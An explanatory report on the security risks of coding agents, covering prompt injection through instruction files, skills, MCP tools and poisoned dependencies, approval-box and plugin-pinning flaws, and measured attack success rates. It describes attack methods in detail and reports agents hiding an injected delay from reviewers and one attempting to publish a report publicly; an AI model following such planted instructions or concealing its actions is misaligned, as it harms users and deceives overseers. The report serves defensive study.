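# Security risks of code-writing agents, and how automated attack simulation compares with other ways of finding them

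## What is a code-writing agent, and what can it reach?

A code-writing agent, or coding agent, is a program in which a language model reads a codebase, chooses tools, and edits files or runs commands to finish a task. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), GitHub Copilot and Cursor are among the most widely used. A developer describes a job, such as fixing a bug, in ordinary language, and the agent does it on the developer's own computer or on a machine in the cloud. The agent has the developer's access, so an error that would once have produced a bad suggestion can now delete files, leak passwords or change a product that other people use.

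*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates code completion tools from 2020, chat assistants from 2022 and agents from 2024. Developers have adopted agents quickly. *AI Coding Agents* (JetBrains, 2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, conducted between May and July, in which 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells such tools, so its figures are worth checking against a source other than a vendor's survey. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched public projects for traces of agents, such as configuration files and signed changes, and found them in at least 71.8% of new projects, against 26.5% of older ones. The sample leans towards active projects, and many of the new ones are themselves AI tools,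 so the share across all new software is probably lower.

### One bug fix, step by step

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it makes a tool call, which is a structured request for one action, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness, the software around the model, carries out these calls, supplies the model's context and enforces permissions.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a project's failing tests, the small programs that check whether the main program works as it should. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* what OpenAI's harness does next. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the agent's permissions, any guidance from the user or project, the name of the current folder and, last, the developer's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a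 tool call. For a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the same task as its example. The first tool call runs the tests, and the error output goes back to the model. The model then uses tool calls to find the relevant source files, read them, and edit the code. Another call reruns the tests, and the loop continues if they fail. Once they pass, the model writes a short summary and the developer takes over. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

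Each step the agent takes depends on what the previous one returned, so the developer cannot know in advance which files it will read or which commands it will run. The developer's request also ends up in the same prompt as everything the agent has read. Harnesses label the parts of this prompt, and model developers train models to give some labels more weight than others, but according to Maloyan and Namiot, this reduces attacks without eliminating them.

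A model can take in only so much text at once. When a long job brings the prompt near that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary can lose detailed instructions from early in the session. For example, it may omit "don't push anything yet" while the developer is still relying on that instruction.

### Instruction files, skills and connected tools

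Much of the prompt comes from sources other than the developer and the code, such as instruction files, which are project files that the harness loads as guidance for the agent. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the most common format, AGENTS.md, which its maintainers describe as a README for agents. Kearns (2026) explains in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* that the file can cover where to find relevant code, which commands to run and what conditions a change must meet to be complete. If it lists test commands, the agent will try to run them without the developer asking. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md, and can read AGENTS.md instead. Because the instruction file is usually stored with the project, anyone who can change the project can also change the agent's guidance.

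A skill is an installable package of instructions and code for an agent. In the open Agent Skills format, which Anthropic originally developed, each skill is a folder. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches a skill's description, the agent reads the full instructions and may then run scripts from the folder. A developer can therefore keep dozens of skills installed and rarely look inside any of them.

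Agents also need to reach systems outside the project, such as a bug tracker, a database or a browser. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* set out an open standard for this, known as MCP. A company makes its data or tools available by running an MCP server, and the AI application connects to it as a client. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, point out that the model reads each tool's description to decide how to use the tool. The description is therefore part of the prompt, and it may have been written by someone the user doesn't know.

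### What the agent inherits

The starting point for Claude Code is that the agent can do anything the developer can do from the command line.

The agent can read and edit files in the project folder, and it can also read files outside that folder. In Claude Code's current default mode, Claude Code asks the developer for permission the first time the agent tries to open a file outside the project with its reading tools. If the developer chooses to keep allowing such reads, it does not ask again.

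Credentials are the keys and passwords programs use to prove their identity, and developers often keep them in a settings file inside the project. To test a connection to a payment service, an agent needs that service's key. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's default mode therefore allows the agent to read the file and send each credential to the service it belongs to.

Network access lets the agent consult documentation and download packages, but it can also be used to send out stolen data. Anthropic allows read-only web requests in the default mode. Commands that Codex runs have no network access unless the developer grants it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI also removes secrets from the environment before the agent starts work.

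An agent may also be able to push, which means sending changes to the shared copy of the project from which colleagues and automated build systems take their code. Claude Code's default mode lets the agent push to the repository it is working in, including the main branch, but blocks it from overwriting the shared history or merging a proposed change that no human has approved. Developers can undo an agent's file edits with a keystroke, but they can't do the same for a release or a change to a live database.

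Most of these questions did not arise with code completion tools, which propose the next few lines in the open file and leave a person to read them, accept or reject them, and decide when to run the result. Maloyan and Namiot therefore see only two ways to attack that first generation of tools: corrupting the model's training data and manipulating its suggestions. An agent can run a command before anyone has read it. Agents also now write much of the code. Developers surveyed for JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) estimated that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code outright, and that they had written about 27% themselves with no AI help.

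### Approval prompts, automatic modes and sandboxes

Vendors limit this reach with approval rules, which determine whether an action runs, and sandboxes, which limit what a running action can touch. A sandbox is an isolated environment where commands run without reaching the real machine or network, but real products often isolate commands only partly, for example by letting them change only the project folder.

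Claude Code offers a range of approval settings, which Anthropic calls permission modes. The main ones are these:

| Mode | What runs without asking the developer |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files and running read-only commands |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file operations inside the project |
| Plan | Research and a written plan, with source edits normally on hold until the developer approves |
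| Auto | Most actions, with a second model reviewing the riskier ones |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no review |

Manual approval depends on people reading the prompts, though it looks like the safest of these options for everyday work. Huang and colleagues describe "click fatigue", in which users approve requests in batches without looking. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to measure the effect. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

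Real developers may well do better than 13.6%, since Anthropic was making the case for its own new default and people in a test environment have less to lose than people working on their own code. Still, data from ordinary use also suggest that users refuse little. They approve 97% of permission prompts, and although most of those prompts are presumably harmless, a rate that high leaves little room for careful refusal. Many people also skip the prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, although in the survey for Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

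Claude Code now usually starts in auto mode. The harness first applies any rules the developer has set, then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, the second model. When Claude Code itself sends the request, the classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the contents of files or web pages, so hostile text in them cannot reach it directly. A separate check scans those contents for suspicious instructions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the developer. These safeguards don't guarantee safety, and in the study above the classifier let through about one dangerous command in nine.

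Codex relies more heavily on the sandbox. By default, its commands can change files only in the current workspace, and according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the same limits apply to any program the agent starts, such as a package manager or a test runner. The agent can work within those limits without approval. To go beyond them, it needs approval from the developer or, in a setting called Auto-review, from a separate reviewing agent. OpenAI separates the two roles because training pushes the working agent to finish its task, which may lead it to treat a boundary as an obstacle.

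A sandbox protects only what lies outside it. If a developer puts credentials inside and also opens the network, a malicious project can still steal them. Codex also does not sandbox tools from MCP servers, as Bolin notes, so those tools have to enforce their own limits.

### Terms for attacks and tests

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that makes it follow an attacker instead of its user. The text might be in a bug report, a web page or the output of a tool. Many researchers call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from hostile text that someone types directly into the model's input. Prompt injection works because, as Huang and colleagues put it, language models cannot perfectly tell instructions from data.

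A jailbreak is a rewording of a harmful request that gets a model to comply when it would otherwise refuse. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections. The user in a typical jailbreak has bad intentions, such as getting help to write malware, while the user in a prompt injection is usually the victim and may have only asked for a bug fix.

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this for Anthropic in a two-week pilot. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that were new to Anthropic. Across both sets, the share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were built to find failures, so these percentages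 are a poor guide to how often the classifier errs in ordinary use. In automated red teaming, a program, usually another language model, writes the attacks, tries them and revises them.

Any such test needs a threat model, which states who attacks, what they control and what they want. Maloyan and Namiot distinguish three levels of attacker. The weakest can only place content where an agent might read it, such as a comment on a public project. A stronger one can also publish skills or MCP servers, and the strongest can intercept network traffic as well. Attackers' aims range from stealing data and planting malicious code to gaining wider access, disrupting work and keeping access for later. Maloyan and Namiot assume that the attacker cannot edit the agent's built-in instructions or tamper with the channel between user and agent. Readers need these assumptions to interpret the results, because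 a defence that stops an attack through a stranger's comment may do nothing about a skill that the developer installed on purpose.

Threat models of this kind also leave out no-attacker failures, in which an agent does harm during ordinary work without anyone intending it. In one near miss at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A tester who starts by asking who the attacker is would have no particular reason to test for such a failure.

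## How can text in a project take over a coding agent?

An attacker who can do no more than add text to a public project can sometimes run commands on the computer of a developer who uses it. The attacker needs neither a password nor a flaw in the operating system, because the coding agent already has access and may follow the text. The argument has four premises:

1. The model receives instructions and data in one stream of text.
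2. To do its job, the agent must read material that strangers wrote.
3. The agent holds the developer's authority.
4. The agent acts without anyone reviewing each action.

When all four conditions hold, a stranger's text can end up as a command that runs with the developer's access. This establishes only that it can happen, and experiments are needed to find out how well a particular agent resists and so how often it does happen.

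Unlike older software, language models receive instructions and data in the same stream. A photo viewer does not follow instructions written in a photograph. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a coding agent takes in the developer's request, the project's files and live data from connected services as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Almost anything the agent reads can therefore carry an attack. In Windsurf, another coding tool, even a file's name could carry one, because the tool added file names to the prompt.

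Vendors and developers can change what a coding agent has access to and how its actions are reviewed, but the single stream that carries both instructions and project text is harder to remove because it is part of how the model works.

### Which premise each defence attacks

| Premise | Defences against it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and data share one stream | Training models to rank their sources, separate channels for data, filters for hostile text | Attackers can revise their text until it works |
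| The agent reads strangers' material | Keeping agents away from untrusted projects, fixing exact package versions | Reading other people's code is much of the job |
| The agent holds the developer's authority | Sandboxes, removing credentials, limiting network access | Anything left inside is still at risk, and sandboxes have flaws |
| Nobody reviews each action | Human approval, automatic review by a second model | Reviewers tire, or see only part of the action |

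Instructions and data reach the model in the same stream of text, so developers train models to give the harness's standing instructions the highest priority, followed by the user's request and then tool output. Maloyan and Namiot cite Anthropic's figure that Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, blocked 88% of injections, which means about one in eight succeeded. Some research methods have done better. StruQ, which puts instructions and data in separate channels, reduced the attack success rate to below 2%, and SecAlign, which trains the model to prefer the legitimate instruction, reduced it from 96% to 2%.

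Low figures like these can mislead because they depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Maloyan and Namiot list six detection systems that attacks had reportedly bypassed less than 12% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the same systems with methods that revise the attack based on the results, 78% to 93% of attacks succeeded.

Another approach is to limit what the agent can do if the model is fooled. CaMeL, a research design, constrains the order of the agent's actions so that outside text cannot redirect them. It completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set for agents, with provable security. It is probably hard to apply to coding, because a coding agent has to choose each step based on the result of the previous one.

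NVIDIA advises developers to "assume prompt injection", limit agents' autonomy, require human approval for sensitive actions, and isolate agents. One of its tests supports this advice. Cursor's safeguards blocked a direct attempt to inject a command through a bug report, but Cursor installed a malicious package from a proposed change, and the package ran hidden code during installation.

### When the approval box is wrong

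Human approval fails when people stop reading the prompts, and can fail even if they read them in full. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) describes research by the security company Wiz on six coding tools. Wiz built a project containing a symbolic link, a file that silently redirects to another file. The agent asked permission to edit what looked like a harmless settings file, but the edit changed a file that controls who can log in to the computer.

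In Claude Code, the real target appeared in the model's reasoning, but the approval box named only the harmless file. Windsurf wrote the change to disk before showing its accept and reject buttons. Amazon, Cursor and Google had fixed their tools by the time Wiz published its findings in July 2026, and there was no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

Anthropic disputed that this was a vulnerability. It told Wiz that it was "outside our threat model" because the developer had chosen to trust the folder and then approved the edit. It also said that Claude Code had begun warning about such links in February, before Wiz's report. The argument about approval is weak, because a developer who approves an edit to one file has not agreed to an edit to another. Anthropic's position works only if trusting a folder already means accepting whatever its contents can do.

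Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all display a prompt asking whether the developer trusts a newly opened project, with "yes" as the default. Researchers at Adversa AI found that choosing "yes" can also start helper programs defined by the project, before the model does any reasoning. An earlier version of Claude Code's prompt warned about this and let developers trust the folder with the helpers switched off, but Anthropic later removed that option. The attack does not depend on fooling the model, so even a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented it.

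### A harmful script that looked routine

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published an attack that got past automatic review. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf ran Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in Auto-review, with no plugins or special settings, and asked each to test the security of an open-source library.

The researchers had added a script to their copy of the library that seemed to run familiar code checks but also started a harmful program. They had also added a decoy file that made the program look harmless. The project's README, its introductory documentation, recommended the script as a way to find security problems and contained no suspicious instructions. The user wanted a security test and the project appeared to supply one, so the agent inspected the script, judged it safe and ran it without asking.

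The automatic reviewer's design may partly explain this. Claude Code's classifier does not see the contents of project files, so it has to judge a script largely from the proposed command and the developer's request. In this case, the command matched the request well.

Milanov and Khlaaf developed the attack against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Sonnet 5 sometimes detected that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 sometimes detected that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, neither found any. Agents sometimes catch cruder attacks. When the maintainer of a testing tool called jqwik added an instruction for agents to delete the tool's tests and code,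 Claude Code detected it and stopped, but other agents did not.

The researchers repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but published no success rate. Their work therefore shows that the attack is possible, but not how reliable it is.

The AI Now Institute argues in its summary that changes to the model cannot fix the flaw, and that nobody should let an agent read untrusted material if it can also run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI agrees that training cannot remove the weakness but rejects the idea that it undermines AI's role in defensive security. Mahammadli blames a common setup that puts untrusted data, command execution and sensitive access into a single process protected only by a classifier.

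The main question is whether isolation works. Milanov and Khlaaf point to two published flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox and argue that an attacker who can already run code may find a way out. Their own attack ran code but did not attempt an escape. The attack is therefore strong evidence against relying on automatic approval alone, but much weaker evidence against running an agent on a disposable machine with no credentials and no network.

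### A project with no harmful command in it

In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) investigated whether an attacker could take over a machine without putting any malicious code in the project. They work with 0DIN, Mozilla's network for finding security flaws in AI.

In Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration, a developer asks Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent installs the required packages and tries to start the software, which stops with an error message that includes the setup command to run first. The agent runs that command, which starts a script that fetches a value from an internet record the attacker controls and executes it. The attacker now has a live session on the developer's computer, with access to the developer's files and keys, while the developer sees only a message that the environment is ready. Hall and Engelbrecht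 write that Claude Code "decided to fix an error" and never chose to open that session.

Since the harmful command is stored outside the project, the attacker can change it at any time without leaving a trace in the project's history. But the script that downloads an unknown command and runs it is in the project, where anyone can read it, and careful reviewers treat that pattern as a warning sign. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore overstate the problem when they conclude that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch the attack.

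The case also shows the limits of the shared-stream explanation. Even a model that could perfectly separate its user's instructions from everything else would have run the script, because the user asked it to get the project running and following the project's setup steps is the normal way to do that. A person who followed the same steps without reading the script would have run it too. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore advise agent makers to have the agent show the developer what a setup command will really run, including the contents of any script it calls and anything that script downloads.

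### A dependency that rewrote the agent's instructions

Software projects rely on dependencies, which are packages of other people's code that run as part of the project. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack by someone who already controls one of these packages.

NVIDIA's security testers set up a small program that printed a greeting and asked Codex to change the wording. Codex was working in an isolated cloud environment with the agent's internet access off. When it built the program, code from a dependency also ran. That code checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, wrote a new AGENTS.md file with instructions to ignore the developer's request, add a five-minute delay to the program and not mention the delay. Codex followed the instructions. It also left a comment in the code asking other AI systems not to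 mention the delay, and the summary of the proposed change omitted it.

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. Seven weeks later OpenAI concluded that it did not significantly increase the risk a compromised dependency already poses, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment" but maintains that agents add something new to the existing risk.

OpenAI is right about access, though the agent contributes to the attack in another way. The attacker's code was running before the agent read any of the new file, and it could have altered the source code or copied data without the agent's help.

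Ordinary malware follows a fixed script and may fail in an unfamiliar setting, but a hijacked agent can adapt, working out for itself how to reach a goal the attacker has given it in plain language. In a test by Liu and colleagues, an agent with hidden instructions to find cloud credentials began by searching the entire disk, identified this as inefficient, and narrowed the search to the user's own folder.

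The agent also helps hide the sabotage. It writes the summary that a busy reviewer reads first, and it presents the sabotage as finished work. The change then moves from a temporary, isolated environment into the permanent project, where it would remain even if someone later removed the bad dependency. Any reviewer who reads the changed lines can still see the delay, though. OpenAI asked about this, and NVIDIA answered that manual review of changes has its limits.

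OpenAI's reply also applies only when the attack starts with a compromised dependency. Backslash Security describes an injection into the command-line version of Codex through an AGENTS.md file, which the agent trusted implicitly, and recommends auditing such files as if they were executable code. Milanov and Khlaaf also got versions of their attack to work through instruction files. An attacker who starts with a file in a public project has no code running on the victim's machine until the agent runs it, so the agent adds much more to the attack than a misleading summary.

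### How often do hidden instructions work?

Demonstrations like these are designed to succeed, so they don't show how often injections work. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIShellJack, an automated test that measures this for Cursor and GitHub Copilot across many kinds of harm.

The researchers wrote 314 hidden instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. They took the commands from an open-source library that security teams use to check their detection tools. They reworded the descriptions to remove giveaways such as "steal" and presented each command as a routine step to complete before other work. They put each instruction in a coding rule file, an instruction file that developers often download from public collections. AIShellJack gave the agent an ordinary programming task in a project containing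 the file and recorded which commands the agent ran.

The attacks succeeded 41% to 84% of the time, depending on the tool and model. Both Cursor and Copilot were vulnerable, and the programming language made little difference. The agents searched for keys, created user accounts and scheduled tasks that would give an attacker continued access.

These figures come from 2025, from Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot 1.102 running models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they are a poor guide to current versions. The test also switched on automatic execution, so it assumed that nobody reviewed the commands. Developers who read each command would presumably stop some of the attacks. On the other hand, the attacks all followed one plain template and did not adapt when they failed, whereas a determined attacker would try something else. Blocking the terminal would not fully prevent these attacks,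 because an agent can write the harmful step into source code that the developer later runs.

### How the user's request changes the risk

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the innocent user's request in *Beyond the Payload*, whereas AIShellJack varied the attacker's text. They planted code in 20 real open-source projects. If the code ran, it would send a secret file to an attacker. They counted an attack as successful when their test server received the file. The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4, allowed to act without approval, in 1,920 runs that combined four tasks, four styles of request and three sets of skills and rules.

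| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The agent's task mattered most. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent treats installation files as something to inspect and test files as something to run. Installation is hard to compare directly with the other three tasks, because its planted code was in a configuration file and theirs was in a test file. The gap between running tests and fixing bugs is easier to interpret because both tasks used a test file. An agent asked to run the tests executes that file, whereas an agent fixing a bug may need to run only a few of the tests.

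These attacks used poisoned code and no persuasive text. As in the 0DIN case, the harm could occur while the agent was doing exactly what its user asked.

The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, vague requests lowered the attack's success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%, and requests full of typing errors left it about the same, at 26.5%. The evidence that style has any effect is thin (p = 0.048 across all the styles). The study gives two conflicting explanations for the drop. One is that a vague request makes the agent explore more thoroughly and so discover the planted code. The other is that a terse request makes the agent stop sooner. In a pair of runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent made 52 tool calls after a full request and 37 after a terse one, when it stopped before reaching the poisoned tests. The second explanation fits better, since agents with terse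 requests also completed fewer tasks. If it is right, vague requests are not a useful defence, because they reduce attacks by leaving work unfinished.

Security rules in the prompt barely reduced the attack success rate, from 22.6% to 22.3%. They raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.5% to 14.8%, but the warning often came after the code had already run.

The choice of agent made a larger difference. With no added skills or rules, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 22.6% of runs in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative, so the software around the model seems to matter as well as the model. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 6.6%. But the study's records show no completed tasks in the 610 Claude Code runs it could score, and fewer completed tasks for OpenCode than for Codex. Either the scoring failed or the low rates were partly due to agents not getting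 far enough to run the planted code.

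## How do plugins, packages and build pipelines add to the risk?

Most of the attacks described so far start with a project the developer has chosen to open. An attacker can also go through the software around the project, which is called a supply-chain attack. The attacker can tamper with the coding agent's own software, get the agent to install something harmful, or write to a build pipeline where an agent works unattended.

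Supply-chain attacks are older than coding agents, so it helps to ask whether the harm in each case would still have happened if the model had never followed a hostile instruction. If so, the remedies are mostly those that security teams already use for other software.

### A tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace

Anthropic makes an extension (an add-on for code editors) that runs Claude Code inside editors such as Cursor. On 29 October 2026 an attacker put an altered copy in Cursor's extension marketplace, which delivered it as a normal update. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that this lasted from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, about 11 hours. Cursor says at most 5,000 users were affected.

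The attack began at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses. Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a shared storage area. According to Inc. Russia, attackers broke into Fireworks' development systems on 24 October, after a security failure at a cloud provider that Fireworks used. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the attackers used Cursor's key to copy records of past coding-agent sessions, some of which contained readable credentials, and then used those credentials to get into several of Cursor's business tools. Cursor noticed the activity and revoked the key, as TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports, but by then the attackers held another credential that could publish extensions.

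The session records are the only part of this attack specific to coding agents. A full session record can preserve any credentials the agent used, long after the developer has forgotten about them. Most of these records dated from 2025, and Cursor says the exposed credentials belonged to fewer than 0.01% of its customers. They still got the attacker into Cursor's tools.

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reports that the altered extension ran as soon as the editor loaded it, authorising the attacker's key to log in to the computer, opening a hidden connection to the attacker's server and setting itself to restart with the machine. It also sent back the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like credentials. According to Cursor, the attacker could not have logged in to most Mac and Windows machines, because turning on remote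 login requires administrator rights that the extension lacked. The attacker could therefore probably have logged in to well under 5,000 computers.

The harmful code never passed through the model, and Claude Code's permission prompts apply only to actions that the model proposes. In a similar case in 2025, a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake programming extension in Cursor, according to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*. A careful user might have noticed that the extension was an imitation, but the October 2026 listing was genuine. "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real," said Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, who recommends watching what extensions do, since a coding extension has no good reason to install login keys.

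### Plugins that could change after review

A plugin is a package of additions to an agent, such as skills and MCP server settings. The open-source software company Red Hat (2026) warns that nothing in a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox and that every part has the user's full permissions. A skill may call a script that contacts an outside server, even though the user agreed only to install the plugin.

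Pinning should stop a safe plugin from turning harmful later. A reviewer approves one version, and the marketplace records its fingerprint, a long string calculated from the code. The agent should then install only code that matches that fingerprint.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that they had received it. Git, which stores the versions, normally allows a branch, or line of development, to have a name that looks like a version's fingerprint. In three of the agents, an attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could use such a name to make the agent fetch different code. Gemini CLI had a separate weakness with the same result.

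The attack needed no action from the user, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. The substituted code could arrive the next time the marketplace pinned a new version of a plugin the user already had. The error was in the harness, so a better model would not have helped.

AIR, a security company, says the flaw affected millions of agents, meaning they were exposed to it, not that they were attacked. An attacker also needed control of a plugin's repository. For three of the four agents, that repository had to be on a host that allows fingerprint-like names, as Bitbucket does but GitHub does not. Taking over a repository seems feasible, since AIR reports 925 hijacked skills that had reached 134,000 agents. In Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), AIR calls the whole chain "proven end to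 end", but it demonstrated the takeovers and the pinning flaw separately. AIR sells its own marketplace, so it gains if companies distrust the public ones.

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told the vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. When AIR published its findings in September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, pointed to its ban on such names. AIR replied that Copilot also accepts repositories from other hosts. Google has retired Gemini CLI and does not plan to fix it, so existing installations remain vulnerable.

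### How common are malicious skills?

With skills, the model's judgment starts to matter, because the agent may or may not follow the instructions they contain.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that one marketplace, SkillsMP, hosts more than 1.6 million skills. It also cites two findings about another marketplace, ClawHub. The security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills there, or about 2%, and the security company Antiy documented a single campaign that had uploaded 1,184 malicious skills. The paper also cites a finding that over 26% of skills in major marketplaces have a security defect, but that figure includes honest mistakes. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. The surveys covered different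 collections, so there is no reliable overall rate. They also counted the skills on offer, while a developer's risk depends on which ones people install.

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills published on ClawHub. Two accounts had uploaded 81% of them, and 86% used the same trick of disguising malware as another program that the skill needed. Both percentages are probably inflated, because the researchers started from public reports and then searched for other skills by the same accounts. They were therefore more likely to find large, known campaigns than a careful attacker who published one skill.

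Most of these skills delivered ordinary malware that a person following the same setup instructions would also have installed. Only 12 of the 703 were designed to control the agent's behaviour, for example by changing its goals or telling it to ignore safety rules. One skill in the collection made every later session start by downloading and running the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Another was written to change the agent's purpose so that the agent would collect other agents' instructions and spread.

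To test scanners against a wider range of attacks, Guo and colleagues added 3,214 computer-generated skills, each checked in a sandbox to confirm that it worked, and 27 from existing tools' own tests. They also included 4,000 harmless skills, the most downloaded on ClawHub. The best scanner, Sentry's in its full mode, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the harmless ones. If 2% of the skills in a marketplace were malicious, which is close to Snyk's figure, then out of 10,000 skills this scanner would catch about 197 of the 200 malicious ones and raise about 2,300 false alarms. More than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong, though the false-alarm rate may differ for less popular skills.

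VirusTotal, a Google service that combines many antivirus engines, raised only four false alarms but caught 21.6% of the malicious skills. It caught 87.9% of the 703 real ones, because most of them delivered known malware, which it recognises well. But it caught only 9.1% of the 33 real skills that stole credentials. A company that chose a scanner by its record on past attacks might therefore pick VirusTotal and lose most of that protection as soon as attackers changed their method.

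Several scanners were also worse at detecting malicious instructions than malicious code. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the skills with malicious code but 74.8% of those that relied on malicious instructions. Sentry's scanner was an exception, at 97.6% for instructions. Instructions are hard to judge because harmless skills also tell the agent what role to play and what to do first, so the scanner has to determine whether those instructions serve the skill's stated purpose.

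### Do agents follow malicious skills?

Once a developer has installed a malicious skill, some agents do little to resist it. Yang and colleagues took 471 harmful real-world shell commands and had each of six language models write every command into a harmless-looking skill, which produced 2,826 skills. Their example presents the command as a required first step, much like the hidden instructions in the AIShellJack tests.

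Gemini CLI tried to run the harmful command in about 96% of runs, and Qwen Code, another coding agent, did so in 72% to 74%. The gap was widest for commands that send data out, at 95.5% for Gemini CLI and 38.5% for Qwen Code. Which model wrote the skill made almost no difference. When an attack failed, it was rarely because the agent had recognised a threat. The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 2% of all runs, and more often they overlooked the step or mentioned it without committing to run it. Qwen Code sometimes declined a step as irrelevant to the task, which is a useful habit even when the agent sees no danger.

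These attacks depend on the model's judgment, since a perfect model would refuse to send a developer's cloud keys to a stranger. But the percentages apply only after someone has installed the skill, and they count attempts to run a command, whether or not it would have succeeded.

The results also cover only two agents, which Yang and colleagues tested because they were available at Transurban, a toll-road company that took part in the study. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) presents the results as a warning to Codex users and calls the skill interface "catastrophically exploitable". But the study did not test Codex, and the two agents it did test differed so much that a third might not behave like either.

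### Packages that the agent chooses

An agent that writes code also chooses which packages the code will depend on, and it often installs them itself. Tencent (2026) calls the resulting risk "ghost dependencies". An attacker can study which packages a particular model tends to pick for a given kind of job, then exploit known flaws in those packages or plant malicious code in them. Tencent offers a plugin that checks the agent's actions before they take effect.

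A model can also make up a plausible package name. If nobody has registered that name, an attacker can register it, upload malware and wait for an agent to request it. This is similar to typosquatting, an older attack in which criminals register common misspellings of popular package names and wait for people to make those typing errors. If a model invents the same name for many users, a single registration could expose them all to the malware.

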